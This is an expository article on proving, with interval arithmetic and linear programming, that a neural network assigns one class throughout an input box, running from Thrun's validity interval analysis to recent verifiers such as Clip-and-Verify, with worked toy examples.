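# Proving or disproving with linear programming that a neural network gives a whole input region one class

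## The question: does every input in a region get the same class?

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image or the readings of an aircraft's sensors, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Running it on one input shows only that input's class. Neural network verification is the field of computer science that tries to prove statements about every input in a set at once, even when the set is infinite. Some of its methods use linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. Sebastian Thrun published an early method of this kind, validity interval analysis, in the 1990s. A yearly competition has compared verification programs since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which took place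 in Lisbon in July 2026.

Many of the competition's problems come down to one question: does the network give every input in a certain region the same class?

### The network and its margin

A feedforward network consists of units in layers, and values pass through the layers in one direction. The input layer holds the numbers to classify. Each unit in the next layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The sum is the unit's pre-activation, and the function's output is its activation. Much of the verification literature deals with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Verification does not change the weights and biases set during training.

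*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper that introduced a verifier of the same name, gives the values of layer i as Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Wᵢ is the table of weights and Bᵢ the list of biases. A forward pass applies this rule to one input, layer by layer. The last layer, which usually has no ReLU, produces one score per class, and the input gets the class with the highest score.

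A network small enough to work by hand will serve as the example throughout. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between -1 and 1, and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)

Class A's score is a constant t, and class B's score is h1 + h2. The input (0.5, 0.2) gives h1 = 0.7 and h2 = 0.3, so B's score is 1. If t is 3.5, the network assigns this input to class A.

The margin of a class over a rival is its own score minus the rival's. Here the margin of A is t - h1 - h2, which comes to 2.5 at the input just tried. With more than two classes there is one margin for each rival, and a class wins where all its margins are positive. (In some networks the lowest score wins, and the subtraction then runs the other way.)

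It helps to compute the score differences inside the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on the verification of deployed networks, does this with an extra final layer. The paper presents the step as a simplification of the equations, but it can also sharpen the result. Suppose one class scores h + 1 and its rival scores h, with h anywhere between 0 and 2. Taken separately, the scores have overlapping ranges, [1, 3] and [0, 2], but their difference is always 1.

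### The property

Given an input region and a class, the property to prove is that every margin of that class is positive at every x in the region. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, state this using the smallest margin over all rival classes, which must exceed zero at every x. One input in the region with a zero or negative margin disproves the property. A tie therefore counts as a failure, but this matters little because exact ties are very unlikely in practice.

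The same statement can be written as a rule of the form "if the input lies in these intervals, then the output is this class." In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) studies such rules, which people extract from networks to understand how they work. A rule applies to the network only if it holds for all inputs, so a single counterexample disproves it.

The example network can be checked by hand. Where both hidden units are positive, h1 + h2 equals (x1 + x2) + (x1 - x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. Where only one is positive, the sum is that unit's value, either x1 + x2 or x1 - x2, and neither can exceed 2. The score of B is therefore at most 2, and the margin of A is at least t - 2. The margin equals t - 2 along the whole edge x1 = 1, so class A wins everywhere in the region exactly when t is greater than 2. No such shortcut exists for a network with hundreds of units,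 but the exact minimum margin, t - 2, is useful for judging the methods that do scale.

### Three kinds of region

The most common region is a small box around one image. One of the competition's benchmarks uses colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and lets every pixel value change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Each photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so the box has 3,072 dimensions.

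Engineers can also write down an operating range by hand. An early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, used 45 networks to choose among five turning advisories. Each network had 5 inputs and 300 hidden ReLU units. One property that Katz and colleagues checked covers an intruder that is near and approaching from the left. In this region, the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away at an angle of 0.2 to 0.4 radians, its heading lies within a band 0.005 radians wide, and the two aircraft fly at 100 to 400 and 0 to 400 feet per second. The network should advise "strong right" everywhere in the region, and the verifier proved that it does.

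The third kind of region surrounds the paraphrases of a sentence. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into an embedding, a point with 30 coordinates, and a small network with 128 hidden units sorts the points into two classes. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) describe the method that produced the benchmark in *NLP Verification*. In one example, they start from "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", make six variants through changes such as deleting a word, repeating a word or changing the word order, and draw the smallest box that holds all seven embeddings. The benchmark contains 1,080 problems with boxes of this general kind.

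All three regions are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. A box around a set of embeddings includes a lot of empty space, and other shapes would fit more closely. But boxes take little computation to construct, and Casadio and colleagues note that every verifier supports them.

A larger box contains more variants of a sentence but is harder to verify. For a set of questions about whether the speaker is a robot, they put a box around each sentence's embedding, extending 0.005 in each direction. A verifier proved that the network gives a single class throughout 88.67% of these boxes. But the boxes contained only 1.95% of newly generated variants of the same sentences, so the proofs covered almost nothing that a user might type. Boxes ten times as wide contained 38.47% of the variants, but the verifier couldn't prove any of them.

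### A proof about the network, not about the world

The class in the property may be the network's own answer at a reference input, as in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), where the property is called label preservation. It may instead be the label a person has judged correct for that input, as in the work of Zhou and colleagues. The calculation is the same either way. It uses only the network's weights and the box, so it does not establish that the class is correct for every other input in the region. For example, a network that answers "A" to every input has the property on every region.

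A region around a sentence's embedding can include sentences that should get a different class. When Casadio and colleagues asked a chatbot to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", it returned "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which left out the question "are you one?" If the new sentence's embedding falls inside a verified box, the network provably gives it the same class as the original, which is the wrong class for the new sentence.

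Similarly, a proof that one aircraft network always advises "strong right" in a region does not show that a strong right turn avoids the collision. That depends on how the aircraft moves, where it is when the next advisory comes, and which of the 45 networks is used next. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyzes this whole loop and finds the system unsafe. This does not contradict the earlier proofs, which concerned single advisories.

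### Why testing does not settle the question

Testing many inputs leaves the inputs between them unchecked. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system ran it through 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judge insufficient to prove that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour. Another team ran an ACAS Xu network on a grid of 2,662,704 points, according to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018). That is only about nineteen values for each of the five input variables. The team used the grid points as inputs with known labels, then used a verifier to check the space between them. The verifier ruled out every wrong label in 125 regions and particular wrong labels in another 52.

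A box with d inputs has 2^d corners, so checking only the corners, if that is enough to answer the question, takes 2^d forward passes. That is 32 passes for an ACAS Xu network and about 1.07 billion for a safeNLP box, which is slow but possible. For the CIFAR-10 photograph, the number of passes has 925 digits. For the largest image problems in the competition, where all 150,528 pixel values may vary, it has 45,314 digits.

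Checking every corner can still miss a violation in the interior. Take a network with one input x between -1 and 1 and the margin ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) - 0.5. The margin is 0.5 at both ends of the interval but -0.5 at x = 0. Checking the corners is enough in the two-input example because its margin subtracts ReLU terms from a constant. That makes the margin concave, and a concave function over a box always reaches its minimum at a corner. A trained network mixes positive and negative weights, so its minimum margin may not be at a corner.

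Random sampling avoids the rapid growth in the number of corners, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose a share p of the region's volume violates the property. Then the probability that N independent, uniformly random samples all satisfy it is (1 - p)^N, which is close to e^(-pN). This probability falls to 5% when pN is about 3. So if all N samples satisfy the property, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the violating share is below roughly 3/N. For a million samples, this bound is about three in a million, and no finite number of samples can reduce it to zero.

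In many dimensions a small share of the volume can still be a large piece of the region. Imagine a faulty sub-box half as wide as the safeNLP box in each of its 30 directions. It fills less than a billionth of the volume, and a million random samples have about one chance in a thousand of landing in it even once. Low dimensions offer only limited protection. If t is 1.9999 in the example network, class A loses on about one part in 40,000 of the region, and 10,000 random samples miss that part 78% of the time. (A forward pass at the corner (1, 1) finds it at once, with a margin of -0.0001.)

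An adversarial attack follows the slope of the margin downhill from many starting points and finds violations far more often than blind sampling does. To defeat such attacks, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks to misclassify particular inputs chosen in advance and to resist attack everywhere else in the box. They then ran a strong gradient attack, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and a standard suite of other attacks, and kept only the 206 planted errors that every attack missed. Some of the networks had only ten input variables. In two networks, the team measured the distance from the planted errors to correctly classified inputs. It averaged less than 0.001 in both, in boxes that reached 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

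These networks are artificial, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often ordinary training leaves errors of this kind. But it does show that a thorough attack can fail to find a counterexample when one exists.

Some researchers reply that certainty is the wrong target. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) argues that most applications tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below a threshold. Its method uses a sampling technique built for rare events and can handle networks too large for formal proof. *SAVER* (2024), a Python toolbox, also uses samples to estimate the probability that the output stays in a safe set. This position is reasonable where the inputs follow a known distribution, as sensor noise may. It is much less reassuring where an adversary picks the input or conditions drift, because the probability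 is based on an assumed distribution.

### Interval arithmetic

To cover every point, a method has to calculate with whole ranges of values. The simplest way is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit for each unit from the limits of the units that feed it. Ramon Moore developed the theory in the 1960s. Its central theorem is that replacing every number in a formula with an interval produces an interval that contains every value the formula can take. In *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (2009), de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder used interval arithmetic to find the input that gives a network its highest output. Recent papers, including *Verified SHAP* (2026), also call the method interval bound propagation.

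Two rules are enough for most feedforward networks. Take first a weighted sum z = w1·x1 + ... + wn·xn + b, in which each xi lies between li and ui. A positive weight makes z smallest when its input is at the lower limit, and a negative weight makes z smallest when its input is at the upper limit. Hence:

lowest z = b + (sum of wi·li over the positive weights) + (sum of wi·ui over the negative weights)

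highest z = b + (sum of wi·ui over the positive weights) + (sum of wi·li over the negative weights)

The other rule covers activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Such a function f maps the interval [l, u] to [f(l), f(u)].

In the example network, both weights in x1 + x2 are positive, so its range is [-1 - 1, 1 + 1] = [-2, 2]. In x1 - x2, the weight of x2 is negative, so the lowest value uses x2 = 1 and is -1 - 1 = -2, and the highest uses x2 = -1 and is 1 + 1 = 2. The ReLU turns both ranges into [0, 2]. The margin t - h1 - h2 has negative weights on h1 and h2, so this calculation gives a lowest value of t - 2 - 2 = t - 4.

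If t is 4.5, the margin is at least 0.5 at every point of the region, which proves that class A wins everywhere. This one calculation covers infinitely many inputs and takes about as much computation as a forward pass. If t is 3.5, the calculation gives a lower limit of -0.5, which is inconclusive because the margin might be negative somewhere or the limit might be too low. The true minimum is 1.5, so A does win everywhere. Interval arithmetic proves the property for every t above 4 but can't prove it for t between 2 and 4, where it also holds.

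The limit t - 4 is off by 2 because it assumes that h1 and h2 both equal 2 at the same input, which would require x2 to be 1 and -1 at once. Each hidden unit's range is correct taken alone, since h1 reaches 2 at the input (1, 1) and h2 reaches 2 at (1, -1). But h2 is zero when x2 is 1, and h1 is zero when x2 is -1, so no input produces both values.

Plotting h1 against h2 shows how interval arithmetic loses precision. It allows the whole square in which both values run from 0 to 2, but the pairs that the network can produce fill only the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), where h1 + h2 is at most 2. The network cannot produce any point in the other half of the square, yet interval arithmetic takes its bound from the worst of these points, (2, 2).

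de Weerdt and colleagues describe this under the name dependency effect: each occurrence of a variable counts as an independent quantity. The plainest case is x - x, which is zero for every x, although for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic returns [-1, 1]. Sometimes one can rewrite a formula so that each variable occurs only once. A network does not permit this, since every input typically enters every unit of the first hidden layer.

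Interval arithmetic also loses the link between a unit's pre-activation and its activation. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) illustrates this for a ReLU whose pre-activation may be negative or positive. The pre-activation and the activation each have their own range, and any pair of values from the two ranges counts as possible. For h1, this would allow a pre-activation of -2 with an activation of 2, although the ReLU of -2 is 0. The same paper ranks interval arithmetic as the fastest and loosest of the main bounding methods. The bounds get looser with depth because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, and there are theorems on how much precision the method must lose.

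A fast method has to lose some information. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Wurm showed that checking whether a rule holds for such a network is co-NP-complete. No known method answers every such question exactly without its running time growing explosively in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The useful aim is to recover as much of the lost information as computing time allows, and linear programs are one way to do that.

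### Linear programs

A linear program, or LP, has three ingredients. There are variables, which may take any real values. There are constraints, each a linear equation or inequality in the variables, such as h1 + h2 ≤ 2. And there is an objective, a linear expression to minimise or maximise. A point that satisfies all the constraints is feasible. A program that solves LPs returns the best feasible point and its value, or else reports that the problem is infeasible, which means that no point satisfies all the constraints together. (The objective can also improve without limit, but not when every variable has a lower and an upper limit.)

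The linear program has variables h1 and h2, with constraints 0 ≤ h1 ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ h2 ≤ 2, and minimises the margin t - h1 - h2. The minimum is t - 4, at (2, 2). This matches interval arithmetic because the constraints contain only the two intervals. Adding the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2 shrinks the feasible set from a square to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). A linear objective always reaches its minimum over such a set at a corner, and the margins at these corners are t, t - 2 and t - 2. The minimum is now t - 2, which is the true minimum, so this one constraint relating the two units removes all the error from interval arithmetic.

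Another way to prove the same result is to require a violation, instead of minimising the margin, and check whether any values satisfy all the constraints. A violation means t - h1 - h2 ≤ 0, or h1 + h2 ≥ t. With t = 4.5 and the two intervals as the only other constraints, the simplex method, the classic procedure for LPs, roughly speaking defines s = h1 + h2 and starts with everything at zero, so s is below the required 4.5. It raises h1 to its limit of 2, then h2 to its limit of 2. Now s is 4, which is still too small, and neither h1 nor h2 can increase further. The problem is infeasible, so no violation exists and every input in the region gets class A.

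Anyone can check this outcome without rerunning the solver. Adding h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 2 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 4, which contradicts h1 + h2 ≥ 4.5.

With t = 3.5, the same procedure finds a feasible point of the LP, h1 = 2 and h2 = 1.5, but no input of the network produces these values. Adding the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2 excludes that point and correctly makes the LP infeasible.

The extra inequality was derived by hand, and the hard part is deriving such inequalities automatically. The weighted sums and the limits of the input box are already linear, so they can go into an LP unchanged. The ReLU cannot, because its graph has a kink at zero, and any set of linear equations and inequalities that admits every point on the graph also admits points off it.

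## Validity interval analysis: shrinking intervals until they contradict each other

Thrun's method avoids the kink in the ReLU by keeping activation functions out of the linear programs. Each program covers only the weights between two neighbouring layers, where everything is linear, and the method passes results from one layer to the next as intervals.

Validity interval analysis began as a way to extract rules from trained networks. By the early 1990s networks could recognise handwriting and play games, but people found it hard to understand what the networks had learned. Several researchers tried to turn networks into if-then rules by translating each unit separately. This works best when units have few connections and activations near 0 or 1, which is not true of many trained networks. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), Thrun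 proposed treating the network as a whole by guessing a rule that links the inputs directly to a class and then trying to prove it. A 2023 survey, *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, lists this among the "explore & test" methods.

### An interval for every unit

The analysis assigns a range, called a validity interval, to the activation of every unit. Thrun's networks used the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(-z)), whose values lie between 0 and 1, so a unit starts with the interval [0, 1] if nothing more specific is known. A set of intervals is consistent if the network can produce a combination of activations that fits inside all of them, and inconsistent otherwise.

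In a rule such as "if the input is in this box, the class is C", the box gives the intervals for the input units. To test the rule, Thrun adds the opposite of its conclusion as a constraint. If the network has one output unit and answers C whenever that unit's activation exceeds 0.5, the unit gets the interval [0, 0.5]. If the analysis finds that the intervals are inconsistent, no input in the box can produce an output of 0.5 or less, and the rule holds. With several classes, one such test per rival class is enough, each with the constraint that C's output is no greater than the rival's.

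Thrun's method has to convert the limits on an activation into limits on its pre-activation, the weighted sum that the activation function takes as input. The sigmoid always increases, so each activation comes from exactly one pre-activation, and an activation between 0.5 and 0.9 means a pre-activation between 0 and about 2.2. The method only needs the activation function to be monotonic, which the ReLU is. If a ReLU's activation is at least 0.5, so is its pre-activation. But a lower limit of 0 on the activation gives no lower limit on the pre-activation, because the ReLU outputs 0 for every negative number.

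Now take the weights between one layer and the next. The variables of the linear program are the activations of the earlier layer. Each must stay in its own interval, and each weighted sum must stay in the interval obtained from the later layer. All these constraints are linear. The analysis then solves a series of LPs with the same constraints and different objectives:

- In the forward phase, it minimises and maximises each weighted sum and applies the activation function to the results. This gives new limits for the units in the later layer.
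- In the backward phase, it minimises and maximises each activation in the earlier layer, which gives new limits there.

A new limit replaces the old one only if it is tighter. The analysis does this for every layer of weights and then starts again, so a limit on the output can tighten the limits on the inputs, and vice versa.

Each hidden unit belongs to two layers of weights, as a later unit in one and an earlier unit in the other, so a full sweep solves four LPs for each hidden unit and two for each input and output. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, with 5 inputs, 300 hidden units and 5 outputs, that is 1,220 LPs per sweep.

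### Why an empty set is a proof

Suppose some input in the box violates the rule. Its activations lie inside all the starting intervals, so they satisfy the constraints of every LP. Each new bound is a minimum or maximum over those constraints, so it can't exclude these activations, and they stay inside the intervals through every sweep. So if an interval becomes empty or an LP becomes infeasible, no such input exists.

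Intervals that stay non-empty don't prove that a violation exists, because they may contain only combinations of activations that the network can't produce.

The intervals can only shrink or stay the same, because the analysis never loosens a limit. A lower limit that keeps rising without passing the upper limit must approach a fixed value, so the process converges.

### The example network

In the two-input example, the rule to test is "if x1 and x2 are between -1 and 1, the class is A." The opposite of its conclusion is h1 + h2 ≥ t. Interval arithmetic has already bounded both hidden units to [0, 2]. The analysis can process the layers in any order, and here each sweep starts at the output, where the new constraint is.

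With t = 3.5, the output layer requires h1 + h2 ≥ 3.5. Since h1 and h2 are each at most 2, each must be at least 1.5. Both lower bounds are positive, so they also apply to the pre-activations, giving x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 and x1 - x2 ≥ 1.5. Adding these gives 2·x1 ≥ 3, but x1 is at most 1. The LP is therefore infeasible in the first sweep, which proves the rule in a case that interval arithmetic could not decide.

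With t = 2.5 the same steps take longer. The output layer now only requires h1 and h2 to be at least 0.5. In the first layer this means x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5 and x1 - x2 ≥ 0.5, so x1 must be at least 0.5 and x2 must lie between -0.5 and 0.5. Then x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 can each be at most 1.5, so the upper limits of h1 and h2 both drop from 2 to 1.5.

The second sweep starts from these tighter limits. If h2 is at most 1.5, h1 must be at least 1, and only the input (1, 0) satisfies both x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1 - x2 ≥ 1. At that input h1 and h2 are both 1. In the third sweep their sum is 2, less than the required 2.5.

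| t = 2.5 | h1 and h2 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 2 | -1 to 1 | -1 to 1 |
| After sweep 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 | -0.5 to 0.5 |
| After sweep 2 | exactly 1 | exactly 1 | exactly 0 |
| Sweep 3 | contradiction | | |

The input (1, 0) in this table is the last input that the analysis had not yet excluded. Class A wins there too, with a margin of 0.5, so the input is not a counterexample.

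For any t above 2, each sweep raises the lower limit of the hidden units by t - 2, until the limit would exceed 1, which is a contradiction. So on this network the analysis proves the rule in every case where it is true, whereas interval arithmetic proves it only for t above 4. But the number of sweeps grows as t approaches 2, reaching 101 at t = 2.01.

Maire (2000), in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis*, studied how quickly the intervals settle. With a single layer of weights, every LP contains all the constraints of the problem, so one run is always enough to find the exact range of each unit. For networks with more layers, Maire found that convergence is exponential on average, meaning that the remaining distance shrinks by a roughly constant factor per sweep. This average doesn't rule out slow cases such as t = 2.01, where the limits move by the same 0.01 each time.

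With t = 1.5 the rule is false, since the margin is -0.5 at (1, 0). The output layer requires h1 to be at least 1.5 - 2 = -0.5, which is weaker than the limit of 0 that h1 already has, so no interval shrinks and the analysis stops. It doesn't produce a counterexample either. A forward pass at the centre of the remaining box, (0, 0), would not find one, because class A wins there with a margin of 1.5. The result is "undecided", and it would be the same if the rule were true but the analysis were too weak to prove it.

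### What is lost by treating layers separately

Here is a network where the rule is true and the analysis can't prove it. The inputs are again between -1 and 1, and there are three hidden units:

a = ReLU(x1 + 1)

b = ReLU(x2 + 1)

c = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2)

The margin is 0.5 - (a + b - c). None of the three pre-activations can be negative in this region, so each ReLU returns its input unchanged. Then a + b always equals c, so the margin is 0.5 everywhere in the region.

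To test the rule, the analysis assumes a + b - c ≥ 0.5. The starting ranges are [0, 2] for a and b, and [0, 4] for c. Since a + b is at most 4, c can be at most 3.5. This is the only limit that changes. In the first layer, c ≤ 3.5 becomes x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5, which rules out a small corner of the square but leaves both input ranges as they were, because each input can still be 1 if the other is 0.5 or less. The inputs still allow a and b to take every value from 0 to 2, so a second sweep changes nothing. The analysis stops at c ≤ 3.5 without a contradiction.

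Each layer's constraints can be satisfied separately. In the output layer, a = 2, b = 2 and c = 3.5 satisfy every constraint. In the first layer, x1 = x2 = 0 is a solution, giving a = 1, b = 1 and c = 2. These solutions don't match, but the LPs can't detect this because the layers exchange only the range of each unit. The first layer makes c equal a + b, and separate ranges for a, b and c can't express that relation.

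The ReLU doesn't cause this failure, because all three units are linear throughout the region. A single linear program containing both layers would find the contradiction.

Two layers also caused difficulty in the first example, where proving the case t = 2.5 took three sweeps. That proof succeeded because the ranges happened to carry enough information back and forth. In this example they carry almost none, and more sweeps don't help.

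### Searching for rules

Validity interval analysis checks proposed rules. Describing a whole network also requires a way to propose them, and Thrun gives two.

Specific-to-general search starts from a single input, such as a training example. The network's answer at that input is a rule whose box contains only that point. The search enlarges the box slightly, checks whether the analysis still proves the rule, and repeats if it does. The result depends on which sides grow first. In the example network with t = 1.5, a search from (0, 0) could end with the rule "if x1 ≤ 0.49, the class is A", which covers 74.5% of the region, or near "if x1 ≤ 0.74 and x2 is between -0.75 and 0.75, the class is A", which covers about 65%. Both rules are true, and neither box contains the other.

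General-to-specific search starts with rules such as "everything is in C" and "nothing is in C." When the analysis can't prove a rule, the search divides the rule's box into smaller ones and tests each of those. With t = 1.5, the rule that every input gets class A is false, so the analysis fails on the whole square. The search then cuts the square in half at x1 = 0. In the left half, h1 and h2 are at most 1, so h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5 requires both to be at least 0.5, which again requires x1 ≥ 0.5. This contradicts x1 ≤ 0, so every input in the left half gets class A, and the search continues only in the right half.

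Dividing the box also helps with the previous network, on which the analysis failed. Cutting each input's range into five equal parts gives 25 small boxes, and two sweeps are enough to prove the rule in each. This works because the separate ranges of a, b and c in a small box leave less room for combinations of values that can't occur together.

When inputs take real values, general-to-specific search may never finish. Even a tiny box contains both classes if it crosses the boundary between them, and boxes cannot exactly fill the space beside a slanted or curved boundary. Thrun also suggests a third source of candidates, a decision tree trained on the same data as the network, whose rules the analysis can then check.

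### The robot arm

Thrun's main experiment used a network that modelled a robot arm, the Mitsubishi RV-M1. The network took the angles of the arm's five joints and computed the position of the arm's tip and the tip's angle to the table. It had five hidden units, and Thrun trained it on 8,192 examples. Some combinations of joint angles would drive the tip into the table the arm stood on. Thrun wanted to find rules that separate these unsafe combinations from the safe ones.

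The search was specific-to-general. It drew a random combination of joint angles, and if no existing rule covered it, grew a new rule from that point. Thrun reports these averages, which count rules for both safe and unsafe combinations:

| Rules found | Average share of the space per rule | Share covered by all rules together |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
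| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

The early rules overlap a lot. Ten rules that each cover 9.79% of the space would together cover 97.9% if they were disjoint, but these ten cover less than a third of it.

Thrun also writes that 11 rules are enough, on average, to cover more than half of the space. This seems to conflict with the table, where the first 100 rules cover slightly less than half. Both figures could be right if the 11 are the best rules from a long run rather than the first ones found, but Thrun doesn't explain the difference.

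Either way, the returns diminish quickly. Going from 1,000 rules to 10,000 added 22.8 percentage points. Rules grew large if they started well inside a class but stayed small if they started near the boundary, where the tip of the arm is close to the table. Because the boundary is curved, no finite number of boxes will cover the space completely.

One of the large rules shows the method at its best. It grew from the joint angles 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and -20°. A box in five dimensions has ten limits, and the analysis dropped eight of them. Under the resulting rule, the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, whatever the angles of the other three joints. The rule covers 17.1% of the space of joint angles.

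This rule is proved only for the network, as with the aircraft networks. It may not hold for the real arm, which the network modelled only approximately.

This experiment also had only five inputs, few enough for random sampling and box-growing to reach most of the space. Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez tried a related approach in *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic* (2003). They also grew boxes from single points, but used interval arithmetic instead of linear programs, and adjusted the limits of each input interval by gradient descent until the output interval matched a target for the class. They scanned the input space with a grid to find uncovered areas. Because the number of grid points rises exponentially with the number of inputs, they chose datasets with at most six inputs. On one of these, Balance Scale, an average of 331 rules covered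 74% of the test points to which the network gave a clear class. A finer grid raised the coverage to 83% but needed 746 rules.

Boxes are part of the difficulty, since their sides can't follow a slanted boundary. In *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, Maire (1999) replaced them with unions of polyhedra, whose flat faces can point in any direction. He carried these back from the network's output to its input. The resulting rules can match the network as closely as desired.

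### The limits Thrun listed

Thrun named three limits. The first is speed, since every check requires many linear programs and a search requires many checks. In his experiments the intervals converged reasonably fast, and he also extracted rules from larger networks. But he warned that a search without some knowledge of the problem could take a very long time.

His second concern was that the rules had to be if-then rules with linear conditions. He had extended the analysis from boxes to arbitrary linear constraints, but still wanted a more expressive rule language. He also wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that a compact set of rules exists for every network.

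Finally, he pointed out that the analysis treats the layers of weights independently and so can miss correct rules, as it does in the example with a, b and c. He thought a non-linear optimisation method covering several layers at once would remedy this. But he warned that a fast non-linear method may stop at a value that is not the true minimum, and a rule based on that value could be false.

For someone who only wants to know whether one given region has one class, the first and third limits matter, but the second hardly does. Wurm showed that checking a rule is hard in the worst case, so no method will remove these limits altogether. But later researchers found ways to cover all the layers while keeping the optimisation linear, and several of them also assume the opposite of the conclusion and use it to shrink the ranges.

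### The idea returns in recent verifiers

Most of the fast verifiers of the late 2010s worked only forward through the network. They computed each layer's range from the layers before it and checked the property only at the end. If the final bound was too loose, they could not use the property to tighten the earlier ranges.

*Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) added such a step. Its tool, DeepSRGR, first runs a fast forward method called DeepPoly. If this doesn't prove the property, the tool adds the negation of the property to the constraints for all layers and uses linear programming to tighten the ranges of the inputs and the unstable units. It then reruns DeepPoly with the new ranges. If the linear program is infeasible, the property holds for the rival class being tested.

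Their worked example closely resembles the one used here. It has two inputs between -1 and 1 and two outputs, y1 = ReLU(x1 - x2) and y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2.5), and the property is that y2 is always larger than y1. DeepPoly alone finds that y2 - y1 is at least -0.5, which is too weak to prove the property. Under the assumption that y2 - y1 ≤ 0, the LPs narrow x1 to [-1, 0], x2 to [-1, -2/3] and the pre-activation x1 - x2 from [-2, 2] to [-1/3, 1]. With these ranges, DeepPoly's lower bound rises to 0.25, which contradicts the assumption and so proves the property. Thrun's analysis would also prove it, in three sweeps, even though it never considers both layers together.

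The assumption changes the order in which a verifier has to work, as Kotha, Brix and colleagues explain in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023). In a forward method, the range of a unit depends only on earlier layers, so one pass from front to back is enough. Once the output is constrained, that range also depends on later layers. Tightening the ranges in one layer can then help tighten those in all the others, so the verifier has to go through the network repeatedly, as Thrun's did.

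The INVPROP method does this without an LP solver, and repeating the passes can help a lot. On one step of a control problem, repetition tightened the ranges in a hidden layer by about two orders of magnitude. The method was used to compute a set guaranteed to contain every input that leads to an unsafe state, and the volume of that set shrank by about four orders of magnitude. INVPROP is now part of α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier.

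*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the output constraint differently. Its method is also part of α,β-CROWN, in the version that won the 2025 competition. For each box, the verifier computes a linear function of the inputs that is never larger than the margin. Where this function is positive, the margin is positive too, so a violation can exist only where the function is zero or negative. The verifier replaces the box with the smallest box that contains the part where a violation is still possible, then computes new bounds. If there is no such part, it counts the box as verified.

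In the example network with t = 2.5, the pre-activations lie between -2 and 2, where the ReLU never rises above the line (z + 2)/2. This gives h1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and h2 ≤ (x1 - x2 + 2)/2, which add up to h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 - x1, which is positive wherever x1 is below 0.5, so only the right quarter of the square remains to be checked. There, the pre-activations lie between -0.5 and 2, and the ReLU stays on or below a tighter line, 0.8·z + 0.4. This gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. The margin is therefore at least 0.1, which completes the proof in two rounds instead of three sweeps.

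The difference is clearer with t = 1.5, where the rule is false and Thrun's analysis shrinks no intervals. The margin is then at least -0.5 - x1, so the clipping step removes every input with x1 below -0.5, which is a quarter of the square. This doesn't decide whether the rule holds, but it leaves a smaller region for the next step to check. In the network with a, b and c, the linear function is the margin itself, which is 0.5 everywhere, so clipping removes every input.

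Both methods assume a violation and keep only the inputs compatible with it. Thrun's analysis carries this assumption back one layer at a time, as a separate range for each unit. Clip-and-Verify condenses all the layers into one linear inequality on the inputs, which preserves relations between units that separate ranges lose. But the inequality is only as accurate as the straight lines that replace the ReLUs. The Clip-and-Verify paper names a 2020 method, Contract-Simple, as a forerunner and does not cite Thrun.

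This step, which the team calls relaxed clipping, needs no solver. For a single inequality, a short formula gives each input's new limit. A more thorough version, complete clipping, also uses the inequalities to tighten the ranges of the hidden units directly.

Verifiers usually divide a large box into many smaller ones and apply these steps to those. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, complete clipping reduced the number of boxes from 7.2 million to 1.5 million. On a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, it reduced them from 142 million to 5.3 million. In a harder control problem with a simulated drone, the verifier took about 29 hours with complete clipping and did not finish within three days without it.

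Fewer boxes don't always mean less time, because clipping makes each box take longer to process. On a third benchmark, nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of boxes but increased the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping removed fewer boxes but reduced the total time to 1,194 seconds.

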